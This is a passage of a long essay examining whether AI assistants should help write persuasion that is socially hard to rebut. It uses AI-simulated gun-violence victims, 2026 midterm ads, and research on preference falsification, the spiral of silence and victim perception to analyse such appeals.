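# Should AI Assistants Help Make Persuasion That Is Socially Impossible to Rebut?

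## What kind of persuasion is this, and where has it been used?

A reply-blocking appeal is a message designed so that disagreeing with it in public looks cruel, whatever the merits of the case. Typically, someone who has suffered, or who speaks for the dead, asks for a law or a vote in words that make almost any objection sound like contempt for the suffering. The tactic is much older than computers, and people across the political spectrum have used it, but it has no settled name, so "reply-blocking appeal" is a working term. Since about 2020, campaigners have also used artificial intelligence to make simulated victims, which are voices, videos or texts created in the first person as if by someone who suffered harm, whether that person is dead, living or invented.

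Making convincing voices and faces takes special tools, but an AI assistant is enough to write the words. An AI assistant is a program such as Claude or ChatGPT that responds to requests in ordinary language, mostly by writing text, though many can also produce sound and pictures or carry out tasks. The companies behind these programs publish usage policies, which limit what customers may do with the models, and behaviour specifications, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how the models should act.

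When a user asks an assistant for an appeal that is socially impossible to rebut, the company may allow the request, but writing the appeal may still be a bad idea.

### The definition

Three features together make an appeal reply-blocking:

1. The speaker is someone whom it seems cruel to contradict.
2. The message ties a policy demand to that speaker's suffering.
3. The design of the message makes an objection to the demand look like an attack on the speaker.

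A set of phone calls to the US Congress has all three. Joaquin Oliver was seventeen when a gunman murdered him at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. On 14 February 2024, six years later to the day, lawmakers who opposed tighter gun laws started getting calls in his voice, which an AI company had re-created from recordings. In the script, printed in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Gun victims’ AI-generated voices are used in messages sent to lawmakers*, the voice tells the lawmaker "you don't care. You never did", and later asks, "How many dead voices will you hear before you finally listen?" Now suppose a senator believes that banning the killer's type of rifle would save few lives. Saying so would mean answering Joaquin, whose re-created voice has already told the senator that refusing means not caring.

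Without any one of these features, what remains is more familiar. A dead boy's voice with no demand attached is a memorial. The same demand from a trade association is lobbying, which people routinely contradict. A bereaved mother might tell a committee what happened to her son, ask for the bill and take questions. She may well silence the room, but she hasn't arranged to, and a member who thinks the bill won't do what she hopes can gently tell her so and hear her reply.

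Design is the hardest of the three to establish because it concerns what the maker was trying to do. Some signs appear in the wording, such as accusations in the second person, a ready-made motive for anyone who refuses, and a shortage of claims that a listener could check. An assistant can often judge the purpose better than the eventual audience, because the user may have stated it in the request, while the audience has to infer it from the finished text.

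This kind of persuasion varies in how hard it is to rebut. A soldier's widow is harder to contradict than a retired general, and a vague call for "action" gives an opponent less to object to than a clause in a bill does. The definition applies whether the cause is good or bad.

### The speed-limit example

It helps to test the arguments on one case, ideally about a subject on which few readers have already taken a side.

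> A campaign wants the county to lower its speed limit. A volunteer asks an AI assistant for a one-minute monologue for the council meeting where members will vote. The volunteer wants it to be in the voice of a nine-year-old killed on one of the county's roads, and to make any opponent of the new limit look heartless.

The request has several versions, and the differences between them matter a good deal:

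- (a) The child is real. The parents have agreed, and a label says that the words are a simulation.
- (b) The child is real, and nobody has asked the parents.
- (c) The child is a composite of several real cases, and a label says so.
- (d) The child is an invention, and the campaign presents the child as real.
- (e) The speaker is a living survivor of a crash, in the survivor's own words, which the assistant edits.
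- (f) No victim speaks. The monologue gives the same facts in the third person.

The first four all involve a simulated victim. The survivor's monologue doesn't if the assistant's edits preserve the survivor's meaning, but it becomes closer to simulation if the assistant adds feelings and accusations the survivor never expressed. The third-person version may not be a reply-blocking appeal. If the writer reports that a driver doing fifty hit a nine-year-old on the school road, a councillor can dispute the remedy without addressing the child. But the writer could still block a reply by ending with an invitation to explain a "no" vote to the girl's mother.

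The volunteer's stated aim is the same in every version of the request, so comparing the versions shows which part of the request an objection to helping is really about. An objection about consent applies to the child whose parents nobody asked, but not to the labelled composite. An objection about deception applies to the invented child passed off as real, but not to the labelled monologue made with the parents' consent. An objection to making opponents look heartless applies to every version, including those with no simulation.

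The example also differs from the 2024 calls in what AI contributes. In those calls, AI supplied the voice, while families shaped how it sounded and in at least one case created the message themselves. In the example, the assistant would decide what the dead child says by writing the words, and the campaign would find a voice for them, perhaps just a volunteer with a microphone.

### Two ways of being impossible to rebut

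"It can't be rebutted" can mean either that no good counterargument exists or that one exists but the social consequences of voicing it are too severe.

Suppose a councillor believes that most of the county's fatal crashes happen at two unlit junctions, and that lighting them would save more lives than lowering the speed limit everywhere. That is a reasonable objection. It may not win, since the county could do both, or the junctions might account for fewer crashes than the councillor thinks, but it deserves an answer. After a minute of the dead child's voice, a councillor who raises it will look like somebody haggling with a nine-year-old. The recording makes the objection socially harder to raise without making it any weaker.

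An argument can be impossible to rebut in one sense but not the other. Many arguments that nobody can answer, such as mathematical proofs, are quite safe to disagree with, and a weak case can be very dangerous to criticise. The difficult combination is a strong case made in a form that blocks replies. The council may then adopt the right limit, but it won't have heard what was wrong with the idea, so it won't have learned how strong the case was. Nor will anyone have said in advance why the lower limit might disappoint.

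How socially difficult it is to reply depends on the setting as much as on the script. The councillor who can't bring up the junctions at a public meeting may do so in an email to the county engineer, or vote against the limit in a secret ballot. So a reply-blocking appeal can succeed without convincing anybody. It can produce public compliance, where people go along or keep silent, without private persuasion, which is a change in what they believe. Either may be enough for a campaign that needs four votes on a seven-member council.

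### Lies, feelings and arguments

This kind of persuasion doesn't require lying, though the two combine easily. The monologue that the parents approved and the campaign labelled blocks replies even if every sentence about the crash is true. The usual remedy for a lie, contradicting it, also works poorly here because the appeal makes contradiction socially risky. The invented child presented as real is the worst combination because anyone who suspects the fraud has to doubt in public that a dead child existed.

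Strong feeling alone does not make an appeal this kind of persuasion either. A child's death on the road is terrible, and a speaker who makes an audience feel that has conveyed something true about the stakes. Argument theorists tend to ask whether the feeling fits the occasion. *Shaming into argumentation* (2006), a conference paper on appeals to shame, takes up the philosopher Alan Brinton's proposal that fitting rhetorical embellishment would reconstruct the situation for the audience. On this view, the speed-limit monologue can acceptably be as harrowing as the crash was. Excessive intensity is the problem, because an overwhelming appeal may shut down dialogue.

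*Shaming into argumentation* describes overwrought speakers who lose their audience, because listeners take the lack of propriety as a sign that the argument doesn't deserve serious attention and usually risk little by ignoring it. Listeners can't safely ignore a reply-blocking appeal, because doing so would look heartless. Dialogue ends in either case, but the reply-blocking appeal weakens everyone else instead of the speaker.

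Finally, argument gives hearers reasons they are free to reject, while pressure gives them something to lose. *Pressure in Public Controversies* (van Laar and Krabbe, 2019) examines when pressure is legitimate in public disputes. It focuses on the kinds used in negotiation, but also mentions a related kind, hinting that anyone who stays unpersuaded may lose the speaker's respect or love. The speed-limit monologue applies the same kind of pressure with a bigger audience, because the councillor risks losing the respect of everyone in the room and everyone who later watches the clip.

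Real messages mix reasons with pressure. The monologue might include the driver's speed and the stopping distance, which are reasons, and a line about people who put their commute before a child's life, which is pressure. A rough way to separate them is to rewrite the message in the third person, without the accusation, and see how much of the case remains. The less that remains, the more the argument depended on the victim's voice, rather than using it only to convey feeling and hold attention.

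### Simulated victims so far

The best-documented cases come from one family. Joaquin's parents, Manuel and Patricia Oliver, founded the group Change the Ref after his murder, and they have long preferred confrontation to ordinary lobbying. In 2020 they released "Unfinished Votes", a video in which an AI version of Joaquin talks about the presidential election he can't vote in and urges young people to choose candidates who favour stricter gun laws. Critics accused the parents of politicising a death to take away the rights of law-abiding gun owners. "They put words in a dead kid's mouth," one wrote on YouTube. Manuel Oliver answered, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, that he knew exactly what his son thought because Joaquin had written his principles and ideas all over social media.

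A harsh reply did come, from a commenter on a video site who, unlike a member of Congress, did not have to worry about reelection.

A Mexican case from the same year, 2020, had a different target. Gunmen had shot dead Javier Valdez, a journalist who covered the drug trade, in Culiacán in 2017. The rights organisation Propuesta Cívica released a video in which a simulated Valdez addressed President Andrés Manuel López Obrador and demanded justice for murdered journalists. Hardly anyone defends the murder of journalists, so few people opposed the demand on its merits, and the president could dispute only the suggestion that his government was doing too little. The video comes about as close as a real case does to being impossible to rebut in both senses.

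The 2024 calls to Congress went out through the Shotline, a website that Change the Ref ran with March for Our Lives, the gun-control organisation that Parkland students created. Visitors chose which offices would receive a call. The site launched with six voices, from separate shootings over about a decade. One was the voice of Uziyah Garcia, a ten-year-old killed in the school shooting at Uvalde, Texas. Another was that of Ethan Song, fifteen, who accidentally shot himself with a gun that his best friend's father had not locked away.

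The scripts differ in how much they give an opponent to argue with. Ethan's parents used his voice to ask for one specific federal law, which would make it a crime to store guns improperly in homes where children live. A lawmaker could reply, for instance, that states should decide or that the penalty is wrong. Uziyah's voice asks what it will take for the lawmaker to help stop such violence, a question that contains no position to disagree with.

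The organisers chose this method because they thought ordinary argument had already failed, and that reason deserves weight. Patricia Oliver complained of the same people lecturing with the same statistics while nothing changed. David Hogg, a Parkland survivor and co-founder of March for Our Lives, said in Michigan Public's *Gun violence killed them. Now, their voices will lobby Congress* that stories change people's minds and statistics don't. That is an empirical claim, and changing minds with stories is a different aim from making opponents look heartless, although the scripts pursue both.

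Specialists mostly gave cautious approval. Each family had consented, and each message stated that AI had generated it. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that with disclosure and no attempt to deceive, this was "not a negative use case". Irene Solaiman, then head of global policy at the AI company Hugging Face, found the voices moving but asked who has the authority to control such a representation. Labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't settle whether the dead person would have consented to it. A week before the calls launched, the Federal Communications Commission had announced that robocalls with AI-generated voices break telecommunications law, after a robocall imitating President Biden told New Hampshire voters to stay at home.

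In August 2025 the Olivers moved from recordings to conversation, when the former CNN anchor Jim Acosta interviewed an AI version of Joaquin on his show. Asked for its views, the avatar called for "stronger gun control laws, mental health support and community engagement", according to Axios' *Parents of Parkland shooting victim use AI to "bring him back"*. Its makers built it from Joaquin's voice, his posts and other writings, and an AI system's general knowledge. Manuel Oliver told Acosta that he understood it was AI and didn't want anyone to think he was trying to bring his son back. He also said that Joaquin would gain followers, upload videos and eventually appear on stage in a debate.

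Reactions were much worse this time. Acosta called the moment beautiful, but *The Guardian*, quoted in Deepfake Watch's *Interview Of An AI-Resurrected Shooting Victim*, described a "hurried monotone without inflection". Others thought the interview was exploitative because living survivors could speak for themselves. Farid, who had defended the Shotline, called the interview a stunt and said that such an interview "can't possibly represent what that child wants to say in any reasonable way". The most likely explanation is that the Shotline played fixed messages that relatives had helped shape, whereas software composed the dead boy's opinions during the interview.

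The interview's script is a weak example of a reply-blocking appeal, because the avatar made mild demands and accused nobody. Manuel Oliver's later answer to the critics, which he posted on Instagram, did block replies. He said that anyone whose problem was with the AI had the wrong problem, that the real one was that somebody had shot his son, and that those who didn't think so were "part of the problem". The critics had not denied that the shooting was the real problem, and Farid had called gun violence an epidemic that deserved a serious conversation. Few people would hold a grieving father to a high standard of logic, but his retort treated a complaint about a method as indifference to a death, which is the plainest form of the definition's third feature.

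Not all simulations of victims are used to press a demand. In May 2025 an Arizona court watched an AI video of Chris Pelkey, the victim of a road-rage shooting, at his killer's sentencing. In September 2025, days after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah, several large American churches played their congregations an AI-generated message in Kirk's voice. At Prestonwood Baptist Church in Texas, the voice told worshippers not to waste time mourning him but to take up their cross and get back into the fight, and they stood and applauded. Contradicting Kirk that Sunday would plainly have seemed cruel. But the message didn't call for a law or a vote, and it rallied people who mostly agreed with it already. To make it a reply-blocking appeal, someone would have had to use it to promote a bill and play it to the bill's opponents.

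Political campaigns have also used dead people who were not victims. Deepfake Watch reports that during India's 2024 general election, several parties made deepfakes, or fabricated recordings, of popular dead leaders to rally support. These videos rely on the leader's authority, which a rival can contest more easily than a victim's pain.

### The 2026 midterms

By the US midterm elections of November 2026, AI-made advertising had become ordinary. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University that tracks political advertising, found 33 such ads in May, with about $20 million of spending behind them. By 4 September it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million behind them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). The count through 11 October was 220 ads and $137 million (Solender, *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, 2026). The latest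 total is $187 million, more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, which puts the earlier figure at around $60,000 at most (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the ads.

The Wesleyan numbers are minimums, because the project's staff find ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for telltale visuals, and they say they must be missing some. In September, 69 per cent of the ads they had found carried no disclaimer. Federal law doesn't require one. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026), two of the project's directors, attribute the missing disclaimers to a patchwork of state laws.

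Most of the ads that reporters have described attack an opponent rather than plead on behalf of a victim. Brumfiel (2026) noted in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that some flatter the candidate instead. Every example in Solender's survey attacks someone. The ads show Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia getting beauty treatments, the Texas Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon, and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania saying that he fast-tracked data centers after taking $5 million in contributions from them. These ads may be unfair, and several attribute invented words to a real person, but their targets could respond immediately without social penalty. Shapiro's spokesman dismissed the Pennsylvania ad as "cheap, dishonest AI bullshit", which no candidate could have said about the voice of a murdered child.

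No news report from the campaign appears to describe an ad in which a simulated victim speaks. That is weak evidence that none ran, because many AI-made ads carry no label and many never attract a reporter. Campaigns certainly did use real victims, sometimes against the wishes of the people closest to them. Contreras (2026) collected the cases in *Campaigns drag grieving families into midterm attack ads*. In Georgia, the Republican candidate for governor, Rick Jackson, attacked the Democrat Keisha Lance Bottoms with ads that used pictures of Secoriea Turner, a murdered eight-year-old, and her mother's emergency call. The family demanded that the ads come down, but Jackson said he would keep airing them.

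An Ohio ad closely resembles the speed-limit example. The thirty-second ad, described in *Recent attack ad politicized Ohio family's death, relative says* (Donaldson, 2026), showed a couple and their one-year-old son, who had died in a highway crash, to attack former Democratic senator Sherrod Brown over his immigration record. The family said nobody had asked permission.

The family's protest points to a weakness in appeals that use a victim. Usually only the victim's own relatives can object to such use without looking cruel. Bereaved relatives can also oppose the cause itself. Families of Parkland victims have taken positions on both sides of the gun debate, and a bereaved parent who opposes a ban can answer Joaquin's voice in a way that a senator can't. A campaign with the parents' consent is unlikely to face an objection from that family, and a campaign that invents a child leaves no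 relatives who could object.

In North Carolina, a victim's father did speak on camera, but he later disowned the ad. *Grieving father claims Republicans 'swindled' him into bogus attack ad* (Childress, 2026) reports that Ronald Hayes, whose son Shemar was murdered in Charlotte in 2024, agreed to an interview because he thought it was for an ad against gun violence. The interview became part of a $17 million campaign by the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican group, against the former Democratic governor Roy Cooper, and the video drew more than 25 million views on YouTube. The ad implied that a prisoner-release settlement under Cooper had freed the killer early, but fact-checkers found no such connection. The group disputes Hayes's account of how he came to take part, as Contreras notes. If Hayes is right, his case is a warning about the version of the speed-limit request in which an assistant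 edits a living survivor's words, because an edit can use only the speaker's own words and still convey someone else's message.

Some survivors in the 2026 ads were reluctant, but Jody Snogren of Nebraska chose to appear in one against the Republican senator Pete Ricketts. As governor, Ricketts had voted in 2022 to pardon a man who pleaded guilty to raping her. Snogren said she wanted to inform voters and had no regrets. Ricketts responded by expressing sympathy for her and defending the pardon, on the grounds that the man had served his full sentence and the crime was decades old. But the ad had named him, so silence would have hurt him too, whereas a legislator whom no ad names can keep quiet.

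## Why do people not answer back?

A councillor who says nothing after the dead child's monologue may have changed her mind, or she may still believe that lighting the two junctions would save more lives and have decided not to say so. People in the public seats can't tell which. The economist Timur Kuran called the second possibility preference falsification and studied it most fully in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition: "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". A private preference is what someone would express without social pressure, and a public preference is what they actually convey to others.

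### What an objection costs

On Kuran's account, people deciding what to say in public consider whether speaking will affect the decision, what it will do to their reputation, and how much they value saying what they think. The last consideration explains why some people object to a popular policy they have no hope of stopping. Kuran wrote, in a paper quoted in the Substack essay *Quick Take*, that such people benefit from "displaying personal integrity", a benefit they lose if they hide their view. In a large crowd, one voice rarely changes the outcome, so people are left to weigh their integrity against their reputation.

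Suppose a hundred residents attend the council meeting. Sixty privately oppose the lower speed limit and forty support it. The opponents differ in how much they value speaking their mind, from 1 to 6, with ten people at each level. An opponent speaks if that value is greater than the social penalty for objecting. All the supporters speak because they face no penalty.

| | Penalty for objecting | Opponents who speak | Supporters who speak | Support among those who speak | Support in the room |
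|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the monologue | 1.5 | 50 | 40 | 44% | 40% |
| After the monologue | 5.5 | 10 | 40 | 80% | 40% |
| In a secret ballot | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40% | 40% |

In this example, the monologue has changed nobody's belief, only the penalty. Yet a reporter now hears forty people in favour and ten against, and writes that residents back the limit by four to one. The fifty who kept quiet all oppose the limit, but the reporter may assume they are undecided or divided in much the same way as the people who spoke.

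The penalty also depends on how many others are objecting. Ten objectors in a full hall look more isolated than fifty did, and if that raises the penalty to 6.5, nobody objects and the room seems unanimous. But if a bereaved father who opposes the limit speaks first and the penalty drops to 3.5, thirty opponents become willing to speak. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Why does the adult world seem a lot like high school?*, Kuran warns that contrived support gives a policy an "aura of stability" even when a minor event could start a bandwagon against it. A campaign that wins a public meeting this way may do unexpectedly badly in the next secret ballot.

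Compared with a resident, a councillor has an extra reason to object, because her one vote in seven may well decide the matter, but she also has more reputation to lose.

The figures are invented, and a real monologue would probably persuade some of the sixty. How many it would persuade is a separate question with its own experiments.

### The spiral of silence

Before Kuran's book, the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued in *The Spiral of Silence* (1974) that people fear isolation, roughly track which opinions are gaining support around them, and speak less when their own seems to be losing it. Their silence makes the opinion look less popular than it is, so others who hold it go quiet too.

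To test this, Noelle-Neumann's institute asked West Germans to imagine that other passengers on a long train journey had started discussing a controversial subject, and to say whether they would join in. In August 1972 the subject was whether socialism would establish itself in the country. Among people who expected that it would, 53 per cent of those who welcomed the prospect wanted to talk about it, against 28 per cent of those who thought it a danger, although the second group was much larger (388 people to 229). The gap was similar among people who were interested in politics and people who were not, so political interest doesn't explain it, but the two camps could have differed in other ways. On two other topics, the losing side was at least as willing to talk as the winning side. Noelle-Neumann explained this by arguing that a long struggle can reduce a minority to a "hard core" who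 no longer mind standing alone.

The effect is real but usually small. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between feeling that others share one's opinion and expressing it. If half of all people speak up, that means roughly 55 per cent of those who feel supported do so, against 45 per cent of those who don't. The correlation was no weaker online. It reached 0.34, or about 67 against 33 per cent, when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about issues that touched their own lives. Villagers arguing about their own roads are closer to that situation than to strangers talking on a train.

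Few studies have followed the same people for long enough to see a spiral. Matthes's *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, which surveyed people three times about unemployment, did find that changes in the perceived climate of opinion went with changes in willingness to speak. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) surveyed members of twelve political communities on Reddit about topics that the members considered acceptable to discuss. People who thought they were in the minority kept quiet 72.1 per cent of the time, and were half as likely to post as people who thought they were in the majority. They were more willing to post in communities they saw as diverse, and less willing where moderators removed more material, although the researchers had expected moderation to make them feel safer. These are answers about what people would post, so they have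 some of the same weakness as answers to the question about the imaginary train.

Zhao and colleagues also give an example of the reporter's mistake. In 2019, after a racist photograph connected with Virginia's governor surfaced, social media users condemned him almost unanimously and leading politicians called on him to resign. A poll then found that most Virginians, and Black Virginians especially, leaned towards wanting him to stay. Some of them may have been afraid to say so online, and others may not have been interested in posting, but the poll doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

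A reply-blocking appeal silences people for a different reason. Noelle-Neumann's silent passengers believe they are outnumbered, but the sixty opponents at the council meeting could know they are the majority and still keep quiet for fear of looking cruel. The spiral of silence would start afterwards, once their silence had led them to misjudge one another's views.

People may also keep quiet out of kindness rather than fear for their reputation, for example when they see the girl's parents in the front row. A resident who kept quiet for this reason would still vote against the limit in a secret ballot, just as a frightened one would, and the reporter would misread both. But a campaign that counts on kind people's silence takes advantage of something good in them, which may be worse than frightening them.

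### Why victims raise the price

A boss or an angry crowd can also make disagreement expensive. Two lines of psychological research suggest what is special about a victim.

The first reason is moral typecasting. Gray and Wegner (2009) argued in *Moral Typecasting* that people divide those involved in a moral event into agents, who do good or harm, and patients, who receive it, and find it hard to see one person as both. Someone seen as a patient seems more sensitive to pain and less blameworthy.

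In the simplest of their studies, 69 people imagined that Sam pushes a tray of glasses off a table and a shard cuts Roger's leg. Each character was either five or twenty-five years old. Participants held Sam less responsible for the accident when he was five, and thought Roger felt more pain when he was five. Laboratories later repeated this with 8,002 people and found a slightly larger difference in responsibility than the original, 0.95 standard deviations against 0.80. The replication is impressive, but the result is fairly unsurprising, since people would blame a small child less than a grown man even without a tendency to typecast.

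Another study comes closer to the case of a victim who makes demands. In its scenario, a man named Jeffrey hides cocaine in the desk of his rival, Michael, who loses his job. Later, each man short-changes a waitress. The 101 participants blamed Michael less than Jeffrey for this, but their average answer was only 0.24 points from the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Even that small difference is hard to interpret, because participants may merely have disliked Jeffrey for framing a colleague.

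The most suggestive result for someone who wants to object concerns a bystander. Participants read about David, a science teacher who shares a train cabin with either an eleven-year-old orphan or a Red Cross pilot when terrorists seize the train. They judged David more responsible for the passengers' later revolt when he sat beside the orphan (2.46 on a four-point scale) than beside the pilot (2.07), and also better able to withstand torture. If the same thing happens in a council chamber, a councillor who answers a dead nine-year-old will seem more like someone who does things to others and less like someone an accusation could hurt.

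Arico (2012) criticized the theory in *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting*, objecting that morality doesn't always involve one agent and one patient, and raising concerns about the data. *The Agency of Harmful Agents* reports studies in which people denied agency to those who do harm, whereas typecasting predicts that people should see them as strongly agentive. These results are more of a problem for the theory's claims about villains than for its claims about victims.

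The second line of research is about moral character. *Virtuous victims* (Jordan and Kouchaki, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 9,676 participants, who read about someone going through an ordinary event. Some of them also read that somebody wronged that person. In one story, Sarah has classmates over to study, and in the longer version one of them later breaks in and steals her iPad. Sarah behaves identically in both versions. Readers still rated the victims about half a point higher for both morality and trustworthiness on a nine-point scale. Victims seemed more moral in five of the six stories. The effect was about a full point for a rape, and too small to be statistically reliable for a woman whose partner at a party ignored her request to stop.

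The effect appeared for victims of wrongdoing but not for victims of accidents, and it seemed stronger when the story described the culprit. A campaign therefore has a reason to include the speeding driver in the speed-limit monologue and leave out the ice on the road. Hearing the victim tell the story in the first person produced the effect for a stolen idea but not for the stolen iPad, possibly because Sarah hadn't seen the theft and listeners had more room to doubt her. As far as moral standing goes, a third-person report of the facts might work just as well for the volunteer.

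Jordan and Kouchaki think people raise their opinion of victims because doing so motivates them to help the victim and punish the wrongdoer, which usually benefits the person who does it. In one test with 801 participants, some imagined that they had publicly defended the workplace system that made the theft of ideas possible. Helping the victim would have embarrassed them, and they didn't think more highly of the victim. A councillor who has defended the present speed limit for years may likewise see no special virtue in the child, but most of the audience has no such position to protect. In the experiments, readers who rated victims as more moral also didn't expect them to behave any better, so the higher ratings look more like taking a side than forming a belief.

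In a University of Sarajevo thesis, *Efekat moralne žrtve*, Bešić (2024) replicated the basic effect with 350 people, though victims and non-victims didn't differ in the way typecasting predicts. In two smaller experiments, the effect was absent when justice had been restored and when the victim had previously behaved badly. Participants also thought less of active victims than of passive ones. If those results hold up, a dead child is close to the ideal speaker, because the child is blameless and passive and the harm can't be remedied. A living survivor who argues with senators would be less protected from rebuttal.

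Nobody disagreed with the victim in any of these experiments. Readers who admired a victim were more willing to punish the thief, but the thief had committed a crime. The case against reply-blocking appeals relies heavily on a guess that these readers would also punish a bystander for saying that a bill the victim supports won't work. Research on the spiral of silence measures silence among people who feel outnumbered, and it provides little evidence about what an audience infers when nobody answers a victim. An experimenter could test all of this at once by having a victim, a neutral narrator or a trade association make the same demand to different audiences. Participants would say how they regard someone who objects, whether they would object themselves, what they think the rest of the audience believes, and, in a secret ballot, how they would vote.

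### The dispute over "absolute" moral authority

Political writers have argued for years, mostly from single cases, about whether victims are unanswerable. The best-known case is Cindy Sheehan, whose son Casey died in Iraq in 2004. In August 2005 she camped outside President George W. Bush's ranch in Texas, determined to stay until he explained what "noble cause" her son had died for. New York Times columnist Maureen Dowd wrote that parents who had buried a son or daughter killed in the war had "absolute" moral authority.

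The political scientist Brendan Nyhan, in *The battle of grieving parents over Iraq*, replied that bereaved parents are citizens like everyone else, and pointed to a father who had also lost a son in Iraq and said that Sheehan didn't speak for him. *Maureen Dowd is brilliant* (2005), a blog post, raised the logical problem more rudely with the case of Kathy Dyer of Ohio, who had just buried her son and asked people to honour her by supporting the war. If Dyer's authority was absolute too, then two mothers who disagreed about the war would both have to be right. Dowd's phrase makes more sense as a claim about who may speak, and how gently others should answer, than about whether the war was justified. *The Iraq war and the politics of grief*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, blamed those who started the war for giving the families so little justification, and its opponents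 for exploiting their sorrow.

Ann Coulter, a conservative commentator, made this complaint in general terms in the 2006 book *Godless*, arguing that liberals choose grieving people as spokespeople precisely because nobody is allowed to reply to them. Coulter then replied to some of them, writing of a group of September 11 widows that she had never seen people enjoy their husbands' deaths so much. The remark drew wide condemnation, which supports the charge that people who answer a victim suffer for it, but the episode also shows that someone with a loyal audience can withstand the reaction. Coulter could also have disputed the widows' politics without the insult, and we don't know how much condemnation that would have drawn.

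Lilie Chouliaraki, a professor of media at the London School of Economics, approaches the matter from another political direction in *Wronged* (2024). In an interview with Azmanova, in *The Weaponization of Victimhood*, Chouliaraki says that the left traditionally raised grievances about injustice while the right accused it of playing the victim, but that right-wing populists have now made victimhood central to their own strategy. LSE's *The weaponisation of victimhood* (2025) describes victimhood used this way as a weapon of the privileged, and says that Donald Trump and the Brexit referendum inspired *Wronged*. Chouliaraki distinguishes victimhood, a claim to have suffered, from structural vulnerability, a position in society that exposes people to harm. Powerful people may claim victimhood constantly, while the most vulnerable may have no platform to claim it.

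Coulter and Chouliaraki would agree on little else, but each thinks the other side's victims are believed too easily. Gray and Kubin's *Victimhood* suggests this is because liberals and conservatives often identify different victims. An audience that doesn't regard the speaker as a victim won't punish anyone for answering back. Chouliaraki proposes questioning claims to pain by asking who gets the blame and "why is this claim to pain worthy of my response?" A reader at home can sensibly ask these questions, but if a councillor put the second one to a dead girl's parents, she would confirm everything the monologue had implied about her.

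People often disbelieve and attack victims, which is the obvious objection to all these critics. Niemi and Young (2016) trace research on this back at least to the 1960s. In a 1966 experiment, Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons found that observers came to think less of an innocent woman after watching her apparently receive electric shocks they could not stop. Later work suggests that such reactions vary a good deal, and Rawlings, Hasenour and colleagues, in *Are Victims Virtuous or Vilified?*, raise the possibility that social and political change has altered them. Admiration and blame can also coexist. Jordan and Kouchaki found their largest increase in perceived virtue with a rape story taken from Niemi and Young's research on victim blaming.

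Sheehan's treatment suggests that she was not beyond criticism. The New York Sun's *Sinister Piffle* attacked her while the protest was still news. According to an article in First of the Month, commentators on the Democratic side began to criticize her judgment too when she later turned on Hillary Clinton and other Democrats. Supporters of an accused person can also claim that the accused is the real victim. Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues (2026) note earlier research in which presenting a man accused of sexual assault as the "real" victim increased support for him.

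So victims are less protected than Dowd hoped or Coulter feared, at least against columnists, partisans and strangers online. They are probably better protected against a councillor who needs goodwill from both sides, and against anyone who would hate to hurt a grieving family. In the council example, the ten residents who still speak after the monologue are those who care most about having their say. In a real hall they would also include people who don't mind seeming cruel. The only person to raise the councillor's point about the junctions may then be someone who has already insulted the parents, which would give everyone else who shares it one more reason to keep quiet.

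## Do victims' stories and appeals to guilt change minds?

The council example assumed that the monologue changed nobody's mind. A campaign would hope to change some minds, and David Hogg's claim that stories change people's minds while statistics don't suggests that it would. Psychologists have tested parts of that claim using messages written by people, and the evidence that stories persuade is better than the evidence that blame does.

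Researchers often report such results as a standardised difference, written d or g, which divides the gap between two groups' average scores by how much individual scores vary. When the difference is 0.2, about 58 in 100 people who received a message score above the average person who didn't, compared with 50 in 100 if the message had no effect.

### Getting lost in a story

The best-known experiments on absorption in stories used one about a murdered child. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, gave students nine pages about Katie, a little girl whom a psychiatric patient stabs to death in a shopping mall. The story was true, came from a book about how people die, and contained no argument for any policy. The students then answered 15 questions about how absorbed they had been, including whether they could picture the events and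 whether their minds had wandered.

In the first experiment, with 97 students, the more absorbed half thought stabbings were more common than the less absorbed half did. They were also somewhat more in favor of restricting psychiatric patients' freedom (96 versus 87 on a scale from 0 to 120), though that difference just missed statistical significance. And they thought better of Katie, which fits the finding that people see victims as more virtuous. Two more experiments, with 69 and 274 students, found differences in the same direction, and when all three were combined, the differences were reliable for every belief the researchers measured.

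None of this proves that absorption changed the beliefs, because the researchers had only measured it. Their attempts to raise or lower it with instructions mostly failed, and some students told to look for difficult words said they had got caught up in the story anyway. The fourth experiment did lower absorption, using a milder story in which a starving boy and his dog, stranded on the ice, refuse to harm each other. Students who read it while looking for words too hard for a ten-year-old were less absorbed than students who read it normally. They also agreed less with the story's values, averaging 4.65 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.86 for normal readers and 4.50 for students who hadn't read the story. Reading it normally therefore raised agreement by about a third of a point, on the values of loyalty and friendship, which hardly anyone opposes.

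Whether the researchers labelled a story as fact or fiction made almost no difference, even in the fourth experiment, where students had to confirm the label before they started. So the volunteer's story about a composite child, labelled as such, might change as many minds as one about a real child. This is also a little worrying, because one murder, real or invented, is almost no evidence of how dangerous psychiatric patients are, and one death on a county road is little evidence of how many deaths a lower limit would prevent.

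### Does absorption stop people from objecting?

The usual explanation for why stories persuade is that they reduce counterarguing, which means thinking of objections to a message while taking it in. Michael Slater and Donna Rouner argued in 2002 that a person can't easily be absorbed in a story and think of objections to it at the same time. Emily Moyer-Gusé added in 2008 that a story often doesn't look like an attempt to persuade, so the audience has no reason to resist it.

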